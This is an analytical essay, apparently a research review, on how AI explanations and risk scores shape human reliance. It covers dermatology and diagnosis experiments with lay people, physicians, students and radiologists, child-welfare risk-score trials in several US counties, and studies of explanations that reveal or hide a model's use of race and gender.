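Whether a rationale improves lay people's average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share p of cases, adding a rationale to the bare diagnosis changes accuracy by

4.8 · p − 6.5 · (1 − p)

percentage points. This is zero when p = 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%. Above that, rationales help on average, and below it they do harm. The classifier in the experiment was right 83% of the time, which gives an average gain of 2.9 points. That gain was not statistically significant, and the threshold is just as uncertain. It also assumes that people would react in the same way to a worse AI, although they might notice its mistakes and trust it less.

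Rationales that improve accuracy on average can still do a lot of harm. If people judged 1,000 photos with this classifier, the rationales would produce about 40 extra correct answers on the 833 photos it gets right and about 11 extra mistakes on the 167 it gets wrong. The patients harmed by those mistakes are not the ones who benefit from the extra correct answers. If each extra mistake did four times as much harm as an extra correct answer did good, the AI would have to be right 84% of the time for the benefit of rationales to outweigh the harm, slightly more than this classifier's 83%.

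The average also combines accuracy on harmless moles with accuracy on melanomas. Across all four displays, AI advice raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which is indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from reassuring people about harmless moles, which can save them worry and unnecessary appointments. The result is disappointing for anyone who hoped such a tool would help the public find more cancers.

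### Physicians with little to lose

The physicians had the much harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photo, with no options to choose from. Most of the photos showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or a skin lymphoma. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and they gained about 21 percentage points with it. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy with any of the displays.

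Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's mistakes. According to Columbia DBMI, Xu thinks that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users treat it as part of the evidence. This result is only weak support for that view, though the view may well be true. If the physicians on their own were right about 11.5% of the cases the AI misdiagnosed, wrong advice could lower their accuracy on those cases by at most 11.5 points. Their accuracy also stays the same when they replace their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, whereas in the lay people's task, every move towards a wrong AI lowered the score. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses would test their resistance much better.

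The clearer sign of independence is how much correct advice they didn't use. With an AI that was right about four times in five, their first diagnosis was right only a third of the time. The correct answer was among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, up from 16%, so many of them probably kept the AI's suggestion as a possibility but listed it below their own, much as the sepsis clinicians accepted part of a recommendation.

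Clinicians' accuracy rose by an average of 25.8 points when they saw the diagnosis alone and 17.7 points when they also saw a rationale. Zewe's article says that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but there were only about 38 physicians for each display, and the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), as DHInsights points out. The data are consistent with anything from a large disadvantage for rationales to a small advantage.

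Rationales may also have helped physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between a physician's confidence and her accuracy was 0.49 with rationales, compared with 0.08 without AI. If the result holds up in a larger sample, it could matter more than a few points of accuracy, because physicians who know when they are likely to be wrong can order a biopsy or refer the patient.

### Students on the physicians' task

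The lay people chose between two answers, while the physicians chose among hundreds, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

The statistical test of this is less convincing than it looks. It counts participants as "deferential" if they gave no correct answer in any case that the AI got wrong, and the share of such participants was about 7 points higher among students. But each participant saw only two or three of these cases. A physician who never looked at the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting them all wrong and being counted as deferential. Students who know less dermatology would be counted as deferential more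 often, even if they also ignored the AI.

A milder version of the same problem affects another of the study's findings, that the most deferential lay people were less accurate without AI than the others (65.8% compared with 72.5%). People who can't tell a melanoma from a mole are more likely to misjudge both of the photos the AI got wrong, even without its advice. Still, people who know little plausibly do follow advice more, often with good reason.

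The measure works better for the effect of order, because the order was random. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who read rationales. That is about four people, since each of the eight groups had about 19 physicians. Columbia DBMI nevertheless presents it as a vulnerability among physicians. By the second decision, accuracy was nearly the same in either order for both lay people and physicians. The experiment gives a modest reason to ask doctors for their own diagnosis before they see the AI.

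Specialists sometimes do better with explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compares the same 76 dermatologists with and without explanations of an AI's predictions. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. The gain was statistically significant but uneven. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

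### Explained advice and the students who were already right

*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, measured how strongly medical students believed each possible diagnosis, not just whether their answers were right. The 257 Chinese students, in their fourth to sixth year, worked through 15 clinical cases with five possible diagnoses each. For each case, they divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. GPT-4o's recommendations were right 73.4% of the time. Some students saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a reason, such as a list of the patient's symptoms and test results that fitted the diagnosis.

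The payment for each case was

2 − Σ (p − x)²

where p is the probability that the student gave a diagnosis, x is 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for the others, and the sum runs over all five. A student who put everything on the correct diagnosis earned 2, and one who put everything on a wrong diagnosis earned nothing. Under this rule, students earn the most on average by reporting what they really believe.

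Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that a student gave the correct diagnosis. According to their abstract, explanations raised it by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when the AI was wrong. But the paper is an unfinished draft and gives two other versions of this result: a gain of 6.3 and a loss of 4.9 in a table, and 6.0 and 4.4 in the text. The reported average gain of 3.2 points fits the figures in the table and text, while those in the abstract would give only 1.9. In all three versions, explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The AI accuracy above which explanations help on average is between 42% and 52%, depending on the version, which is a little lower than for the lay people judging moles.

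The effects were largest when the student and the AI initially disagreed. The table shows the average probability given to the correct diagnosis:

| Student's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Before advice | After advice without reasons | After advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
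| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations helped most when the AI was right and students had started out wrong, raising their belief in the correct answer by 13.8 points. They did the most harm when the AI was wrong and students had started out right, lowering that belief by 14.4 points. In both cases, the recommendation alone caused most of the change. Students who had started out right lost about 44 points just from learning that the AI disagreed.

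When the AI was wrong, explanations did the most harm to the students who were best at diagnosing unaided. Accuracy fell by 10.0 points in the top quarter of students (from 25.5% to 15.5%) and by 2.6 points in the bottom quarter (from 9.2% to 6.6%). The top quarter still did better than the bottom, but explanations removed much of its advantage. When the AI was right, explanations raised the top quarter's accuracy by only 4.2 points. The AI would have to be right about 70% of the time for explanations to help these students overall, and it was right only slightly more often than that.

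### How much weight the students gave the advice

To judge whether the students believed the AI too readily, Khanna and colleagues compare them with someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. In a case with only two possible diagnoses, suppose that a student gives the AI's diagnosis a probability p before seeing the advice, and that she thinks the AI is right with probability μ. Her new belief should be

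p · μ / (p · μ + (1 − p) · (1 − μ))

The top line is the chance that the diagnosis is correct and the AI recommends it. The bottom line adds the chance that the diagnosis is wrong and the AI recommends it.

Suppose she starts at 25%. If she believes the AI is right 73.4% of the time, which is its true accuracy, her new belief is 0.1835 / (0.1835 + 0.1995), or 48%, so she still slightly prefers her own diagnosis. According to the paper's abstract, the believed accuracy of explained advice is 15.2 points above its true accuracy, or 88.6%. Her new belief is then 0.2215 / (0.2215 + 0.0855), or 72%, so she switches to the AI's diagnosis.

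This makes the explanation look more decisive than it was, because the students also overrated advice that came without reasons. By running the formula backwards, from each student's beliefs before and after the advice, Khanna and colleagues worked out how accurate the student must have taken the AI to be:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without reasons | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| Advice with reasons | 88.2% | 79.2% |

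If the student in the example believed the model was 83.9% accurate, that alone would raise her belief from 25% to 63%. She would have switched without an explanation, and the explanation adds only eight or nine points to her belief.

The actual cases also had five options. When the AI is wrong, it could name any of four wrong diagnoses, so it is less likely to name a particular one, and the formula divides (1 − μ) by four. A student who starts at 25% and judges the AI's accuracy correctly should end up at 79%, so following the AI is the right decision even without overrating it. The formula assumes that the AI's mistakes are spread evenly over the other diagnoses. They probably cluster on the most plausible ones, and if so, its advice deserves somewhat less weight.

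The AI's 73.4% accuracy is an average over easy and hard cases, so a student who recognises an easy case should trust its recommendation more than that. But averaged over right and wrong advice, the students treated the AI as about 82% accurate without explanations and 86% accurate with them. They were too trusting in both conditions, and the explanations made this somewhat worse.

Explanations barely helped participants tell right advice from wrong advice. The gap between how accurate they believed right and wrong advice to be was 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 points with them. Mishra and colleagues found a similar result with used-car prices.

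Khanna and colleagues also tested whether showing uncertainty helps, by giving some students a single diagnosis and others probabilities for several. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities without reasons gave the correct diagnosis 18.2% of the time on average, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single diagnosis without reasons. Adding reasons to the probabilities lowered this to 11.6%, which removed most of that advantage. Plausible reasons for the leading diagnosis may make people forget that the AI gave it only a 60% chance.

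One possible remedy is to show reasons only when the AI is confident. In a simulation based on the experiment's results, this raised average accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 when everyone always got reasons. Nobody tested this on students, though, and they might soon learn that the AI is unsure when it gives no reasons. That could help them more than it did in the simulation, or make them ignore the advice altogether.

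### Short answers, lists and step-by-step reasoning

These experiments compared a rationale with no rationale, but a language model can also explain the same diagnosis in different ways. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared three explanation formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026). They asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, to diagnose 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and the others got advice from GPT-4.

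One group saw its standard output, a short paragraph that named a diagnosis and gave little or no explanation. Another saw a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification. A third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. In the table, the last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong:

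| Format | AI's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 5.0 | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the control group. It also beat the standard-output group by 7.2 points and the list group by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that detailed reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the AI's errors.

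The formats differed in their diagnoses as well as their explanations. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate, so the radiologists who saw that format had better advice to follow. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with the standard output, and one extra correct case could raise a group's accuracy by up to five percentage points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step group was no longer significantly ahead. In those cases, its radiologists were right 94.0% of the time, compared with 95.8% for those with lists and 89.6% for those with standard output.

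Spitzer and colleagues reply that this check excludes the cases in which the AI's help mattered most. That is a fair objection, and step-by-step reasoning still did better in a separate regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. But the regression can't adjust for how convincing each mistake was, and the mistakes differed between formats.

The figures for wrong advice are also evidence against the idea that reasoning exposed errors. Radiologists followed wrong step-by-step advice about as often as wrong standard output, which had hardly any reasoning to inspect. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were right, they also followed the two formats about equally often (90.8% and 90.1%). A hospital choosing between them has good reason to prefer step-by-step output, but mainly because the diagnoses are better.

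When the list's first diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis in 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. The list's mistakes may also have been easier for radiologists to make on their own. One patient had a melanoma of the eye that had spread to her liver and bones. The list left out melanoma and put metastatic carcinoma, another kind of cancer that spreads, first. The researchers counted any matching diagnosis as following the AI, even if the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone. The radiologists don't seem to have noticed a problem, since they rated all the formats about equally helpful.

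## Child-protection workers and risk scores

A worker on a child-protection hotline has to judge what might happen in a family she may never have met, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's diagnosis can look at the scan again. American agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year, and for each one someone has to decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator. If a report about a dangerous home is ignored, a child may die, while a needless investigation frightens a family and takes up time that another child needed. Families that the agency decides not to visit often never learn that anyone reported them, so the worker may be the only person who can object when a risk score is too low.

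### A score from 1 to 20

Several American counties now show child-protection workers a risk score for each reported child. The score usually reflects how likely the agency is to place the child in foster care within two years. Placement is one of the firmer signs of serious danger in an agency's records. An early version of the tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also predicted whether somebody would report the child again. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

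The scores run from 1 to 20 and rank children by predicted risk, so a child with a score of 20 is in the highest 5%. They are easy to misread because the risk doesn't rise in equal steps. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills (2026) describe in *Better Together?*, the chance of placement was below 0.5% for a child with a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15, and 48% for a score of 20. A score of 15 is three-quarters of the maximum, but about six in seven children with that score stay at home.

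The Colorado tools use a family's past dealings with child protection and some other government records, but nothing from the new report. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse can therefore get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history can get a high score even if the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse.

Workers in these counties learn roughly what goes into the model, but the screen doesn't show why a particular score is high or low. In most places, nobody has said which scores should lead to an investigation, so the score isn't a recommendation. Allegheny County's tool comes closest to making one. It labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who wants to close one without an investigation needs a supervisor's approval.

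The federal Administration for Children and Families promotes these tools in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) and has awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to try them.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County launched its tool in August 2016 and later found that some scores were wrong. Database queries had returned zero instead of the real count, so the model sometimes missed parts of a family's history. Most of the displayed scores were still close to the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions with both versions.

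Workers often overrode the tool even when its score was right. They closed 34% of all cases labelled mandatory without investigating them, and 43% of those where the correct score would not have triggered the label. They overrode mistaken labels more often, as they should, but this difference is based on very little data. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the fault in a later paper with the same main title, and found only 41 referrals with a mistaken label. If the first analysis had about as many, its 43% has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. The later paper also finds hints of overreliance. Workers investigated mistakenly labelled cases more often than similar cases without a label, and those investigations less often led to services for the family.

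The evidence is much better for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Of those investigated, the agency opened a case for more than half of the first group but only 15% of the second. Even when the displayed placement score was more than twelve points too low, workers investigated children who should have had the mandatory label about as often as those who had it.

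Workers could do this because they still had the information from the call and access to the county's database, which contained the correct history. Many had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later, who had always had a score, would do as well.

However, the workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. Fogliato and colleagues found that they could partly predict the errors from facts about the case, so the errors weren't random. A query that wrongly returns zero causes an error only when the true count is above zero, and the families with the highest counts were probably riskier. Workers who ignored the score would also have investigated those families more often. The results are therefore good evidence that workers didn't depend on the score, but much weaker evidence that they could recognize a wrong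 one.

Workers did take some account of the tool. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the cases the model would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards 71%. But the rate after the launch was about the same whether or not the label appeared. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of the unlabelled cases still had fairly high scores. They also suggest that the tool may have led workers to pay more attention to family history in general, which would help even when a particular score was wrong.

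### What workers said about overriding

Decision records can show that workers departed from a score, but not why. In a 2022 study, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues interviewed Allegheny's workers and analysed their decisions. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the main finding as being that the tool's own decisions would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Fogliato and colleagues' figures are consistent with this finding. With the tool in use, workers investigated 62% of referrals involving Black children and 53% of the others, a gap of 9 percentage points. If the tool had chosen the same number of cases by itself, the gap would have been 15 points. The gap was also 9 points before the tool arrived, so workers kept the tool from widening it but did not close it.

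In the same year, Anna Kawakami and colleagues published a study for which they interviewed child-protection workers and observed them at work. How much the workers relied on the score depended on what they knew about the family beyond the model's data, what they believed the tool could and couldn't do, and pressure from the organisation. An explanation can't remove that pressure. A worker may understand why a score is misleading and still not want to ask her supervisor for permission to ignore it.

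Interviews are limited as evidence because people may make their reasons sound neater afterwards. A worker who says she adjusts for the tool's limitations might be describing what she does or what she thinks a careful professional should do.

### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, avoided this problem by transcribing workers' actual discussions. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers reviewed each report together. The transcripts cover 41 meetings and 207 referrals, and teams could see the score for a randomly chosen subset of the referrals. They were supposed to look at it only after discussing the case and reaching a view, much as in the experiments that ask participants for a decision before showing them the AI's advice.

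When the score matched the team's view, nobody questioned it. One caseworker said that a low score "sounds about right", and the team moved on. Teams mostly found scores near the middle useless, because they had to decide whether to investigate and those scores didn't point either way. The screen also showed the percentage of children placed in foster care at each score, which a team could have used to decide what level of risk justified a visit. No team in the transcripts did this or discussed the percentages.

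Teams engaged most with a score when it contradicted them. They usually dismissed it by citing one of the tool's limitations. The tool relied on history, so it had no information about a recent divorce or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. It might give too much weight to alcohol. It couldn't reflect how much the team trusted the person who made the report, or the fact that a family was already seeing a social worker. In one case, the team thought a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a biological parent the child no longer stayed with overnight.

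Several of these objections were sound. If a mother has just injured her child, a score that leaves out the injury is a poor reason not to investigate. But workers also objected to things the tool didn't do. They often wrongly assumed that it used parents' criminal records, because those records were part of their own review. One caseworker attributed a low score to the family having only a single drink-driving charge, which the model had never received. The workers had completed a three-hour training session that covered the data sources, but some admitted that they hadn't read the materials or didn't know which records counted toward the score.

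Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed a decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a member argued that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about leaving an allegation of sexual abuse to an investigation that was already open, and the team alerted the colleagues handling it. In both cases, the score led people to reconsider evidence they already had, and the decision became more protective.

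Two changes is a small number even if only a fraction of the 207 referrals had a score. The study didn't follow what happened to the children, so we don't know whether the teams were right to be so stubborn. The recordings also date from soon after the tool's introduction, and the county has since updated it. Every score leaves out the latest allegation, so workers can use that limitation as an excuse to ignore any score. If they had been using their knowledge to test the tool, we would expect them to question some of the scores they agreed with.

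### A trial that measured injuries

Grimon and Mills ran a trial that followed 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, they randomly assigned households so that teams of child-protection workers could see the risk score for some families and not for others. Teams of about five people heard the whole allegation, looked at the score if they had one, and then discussed the case until they agreed. They wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, so they were evidently looking at it.

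The county investigated about 30% of the reports whether or not teams saw the score. Teams that saw the scores were no more likely than teams that didn't to investigate high-scoring children. Someone who measured only how often people followed the score would have concluded that it made no difference.

Yet the children did better when teams could see it. The researchers linked the county's records to statewide hospital data and counted six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after the referral:

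| Type of visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

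All six measures fell, but none of the changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. The 21% fall in injuries is compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An index combining all six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not the way of combining them, and one alternative, a count of separate visits, gave p = 0.100.

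About 1.5% of the children whose teams had no score (roughly 35 children) ended up in the worst 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6% (roughly 15) of those whose teams had one. This difference of about 20 children may be the tool's most important benefit, but it is small enough that another trial could easily find something quite different. The tool had no clear effect on later reports to the agency or on removals from home. So there is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the score prevented harm.

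Two results suggest that teams made better decisions about which children to visit when they had seen the score. The children they decided not to visit came to less harm afterwards, by 0.06 standard deviations, although p was between 0.05 and 0.10. Investigators also recorded injuries for about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% otherwise. The investigators weren't given the score, so a high number is unlikely to have made them look harder.

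Teams with the tool were also better at deciding when a high score didn't call for an investigation. Without the tool, children who would have scored 20 but weren't investigated went on to suffer nearly 0.6 standard deviations more harm than the average child. When teams saw the 20 and decided against investigating, the figure was only about 0.1 (p = 0.070 for the difference), so these overrides look well informed. Grimon and Mills also estimate the results of choosing whom to investigate by score alone. Even under assumptions that favour the algorithm, it doesn't clearly beat the teams.

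In the meeting notes, teams with access to the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and about 4 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes mentioned uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think that a summary of the family's history freed the teams to think about what had changed since. This is plausible, and Fogliato and colleagues suspected something similar in Allegheny County, but word counts are a rough measure of attention.

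One possible reason the score apparently had so much more effect here than in Douglas County is timing. These teams saw the score before their main discussion, whereas the Douglas teams had already reached a view when they saw it and mainly had to decide whether to change their minds. Deciding first can reduce overreliance on a score, but it may also stop people from using the score to direct their attention. The counties differ in many other ways, however. Counting reversed decisions would also miss cases where the score improved the discussion from the start.

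### Other field evidence

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), reports a trial of similar size with different results. For 14 months in Northampton County, supervisors choosing which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score, alongside the usual records, for some of 4,752 child referrals. They used the scores more directly than the Colorado teams did. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and hardly changed for the others, and the agency later received fewer reports of maltreatment.

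Fewer later reports are encouraging, but one would expect fewer reports about a home once the child has moved to foster care, whether or not the placement was good for the child. The rise in placements isn't evidence of accuracy either if the score predicts placement, as the Colorado tools do, because acting on such a score helps make it come true. Hospital records are a better test in this respect, since caseworkers don't decide which children turn up with injuries. Baron and colleagues also compared having a score with not having one, so their trial, like the Colorado one, can't show what adding reasons would do.

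In ordinary use, a score's influence may also fade. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large county in the western United States that could display the score only in morning sessions, and compared mornings with afternoons across about 130,000 records. The score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals and moved some other cases to a gentler kind of assessment. It had no such effect on higher-risk referrals, and the effects shrank over time. Vaithianathan led the development of several of these tools, which makes a finding of small and fading effects more credible.

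### Missing facts and wrong facts

Grimon and Mills suggest that the Colorado tool worked partly because its inputs were narrow. The workers knew it summarised history, and they had the new allegation in front of them, so they knew what they could add. At the end of the trial, supervisors still correctly recalled that the score covered only history. On this view, leaving information out of a model can make a team better, as long as its members know what is missing and can get it themselves.

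When a model lacks relevant information, I think knowing what is missing helps a worker more than getting a reason for each score. A feature attribution can list only the model's inputs. If the allegation isn't one of them, the list won't include the child's broken arm, and ten sensible factors might even make the score look complete. The sepsis clinicians had the same problem with a tool that had no data from their bedside tests. A worker who knows that the allegation is missing can see, without understanding the model's weights, that the score can't settle the case.

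The trial doesn't prove this, because everyone in it had the same general knowledge of the inputs. Some of what the Douglas County teams believed about the inputs was also false, and they could use even the true part to dismiss any inconvenient score. Workers need to dismiss the right scores. The harm figures for children who scored 20 suggest that the Colorado teams did, but nobody has checked this for Douglas County.

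In Allegheny County, by contrast, the model miscounted parts of a family's history that it was supposed to count. A worker who knows only that the model uses past referrals will naturally assume that it has the right number. But if the screen had shown "earlier referrals: 0" while her own records showed four, she could have seen the mistake in seconds and reported it, and the county could then have corrected everyone's scores.

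De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this possibility and the opposite one, that workers might have trusted the neat summary, stopped opening the original records, and so missed more children whose scores were too low. Both seem realistic, and the same display could have either effect depending on how busy the worker was.

Showing which facts the model used also differs from showing how much each one counted. In *Sibyl* (2021), Alexandra Zytek and colleagues designed explanations of risk scores with child-welfare screeners, and found feature attributions for the individual case to be the most promising kind. Screeners wanted help with scores that differed from their own judgement. But a list of attributions can mislead even when it accurately reflects the model, for example when a past referral appears to lower a child's risk.

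Suppose, for example, that a model adds 6 points for every past referral and subtracts 4 for every past referral that the agency closed without finding a problem. A child with one closed referral then scores 2 points higher than a child with none, but the list shows "closed referral: −4" among the factors that lower her score. A worker might reasonably conclude that the model treats a report of abuse as a sign of lower risk, and reject a sensible score. Models with several hundred overlapping inputs have many such pairs. The method behind the Colorado scores also sets the weights of less useful inputs to zero, so a fact can be missing from the list just because another input already carries the same information.

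A plain list of the facts the model received, with a permanent note of what it never receives, would avoid most of this. Workers could easily verify the list because they have the same records, and it would have corrected the belief that the Douglas County tool used criminal charges. It would not help them judge whether the model weighs those facts sensibly, which is a job for its auditors. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) reports that workers stress the need to explain these models to each other and to policymakers. To do that, they need an explanation of the whole model more than a reason for each score.

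Grimon and Mills planned to test part of this. In their original design, teams would have seen the score with reasons for one group of families and reasons alone for another. The reasons would have been feature attributions, and teams could also have changed a fact on the screen to see how the score changed. Their local partner found this impractical, so the trial only compared showing teams a score with showing them none. Even the original design would have needed some cases with wrong inputs to test whether reasons help workers catch them, and planting such errors in real reports about children would be unethical. Researchers could plant them in old cases with known outcomes, and ask one group of workers to decide with a list of inputs and another with only the score.

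## Explanations that reveal or hide the use of race and gender

Some caseworkers in Douglas County objected to the risk score they used because they mistakenly thought it counted criminal records. An explanation could have corrected this mistake, but whoever designs an explanation also decides which inputs it mentions. That choice matters a great deal for race and gender, because many people reject a model as soon as they learn that it uses either. In experiments on bail, hiring and lending, researchers varied whether people could see that a model used race or gender and recorded how they responded.

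### A bail model explained without race

American judges decide whether a defendant can go home before trial or must wait in jail. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model for this decision from the records of about 32,000 defendants. It labelled people risky if it predicted that they would flee or commit another crime. The researchers first asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of the 37 facts in the records such a model should use. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, and earlier time in jail and missed court dates topped the list to include. The researchers therefore made their model use race and gender and ignore jail time and missed court dates.

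A program then generated explanations of this model, each a short set of if-then rules that imitated its answers. The usual test of such rules is *fidelity*, the share of cases in which they match the model's answer. Fidelity is weaker than faithfulness because rules can match a model's answers without describing how it reached them.

As an invented example, suppose that a model labels every Black defendant risky and every white defendant safe, in a city where most Black people live in the north and most white people in the south:

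| Defendants | Number | Model, which uses race | Explanation, which uses address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, north | 490 | Risky | Risky |
| Black, south | 10 | Risky | Safe |
| White, north | 10 | Safe | Risky |
| White, south | 490 | Safe | Safe |

The rule "defendants from the north are risky" does not mention race, yet it agrees with the model in 980 of 1,000 cases, a fidelity of 98%. The model's use of race shows only in the other 20 cases, which involve people who live in the part of the city where fewer people of their race live. If race and address matched perfectly, there would be no such people and the fidelity would be 100%. Lakkaraju and Bastani use a case like this to prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead.

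Real records rarely contain one fact that stands in so well for race, but several facts together can do the job. The program found rules without race or gender that matched the bail model 98.2% of the time. Forty-one of the students then each saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
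|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% may be chance, but the gap between the first two rows and the last two is too large for that explanation. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't make them cautious enough.

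Even a model that really used the race-free rules would not necessarily have deserved the students' trust. In the invented city, the address rule would still label 490 of the 500 Black defendants risky, but only 10 of the 500 white ones. Similarly, bail rules that agree with the original model 98% of the time would treat nearly all defendants as it did. People can reasonably object to the use of race whatever the results, but someone mainly concerned with how many Black defendants wait in jail had almost as much reason to reject the race-free rules as the real ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report how often either set of rules wrongly labelled Black defendants risky, so their experiment can't show how much harm the model would have done.

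The researchers were trying to mislead users, but a company could mislead them by accident. Several explanations may match a model about equally well, and a team that always chooses the one its customers find most natural will tend to choose explanations that leave out race.

### Gendered words in a biography

Recruiters use software to guess people's occupations from online biographies, which affects who sees a job advert. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw an AI's suggestion. One group got no explanation, a second saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "she".

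The highlights came from two real models with separate vocabularies. The researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so all three groups received identical recommendations. Eight were right and six were wrong. The AI mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors, so every mistake followed a stereotype.

In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when the explanation showed job-related words and 2.54 when it showed gendered ones. They also overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw gendered words. But their decisions were no more accurate. They were right 58.0% of the time with gendered words, 56.9% with job-related words and 59.5% with no explanation, and these differences could easily be chance. Following the AI every time would have been right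 57% of the time.

People whose explanations showed gendered words rejected more correct recommendations (p = 0.012) and more incorrect ones than people who had no explanation. Participants who considered the AI least fair overrode it 52% of the time, compared with 31% for those who considered it most fair, but the group that overrode it more was no better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

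The overrides changed who was affected by the mistakes. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. Explanations with gendered words reduced this gap from about 19 points to about 10, because participants misjudged fewer women professors and more men. Explanations with job-related words widened it. Spreading the mistakes more evenly has some value, but participants had not become better at recognising them, which an employer that tracked only the gap would miss.

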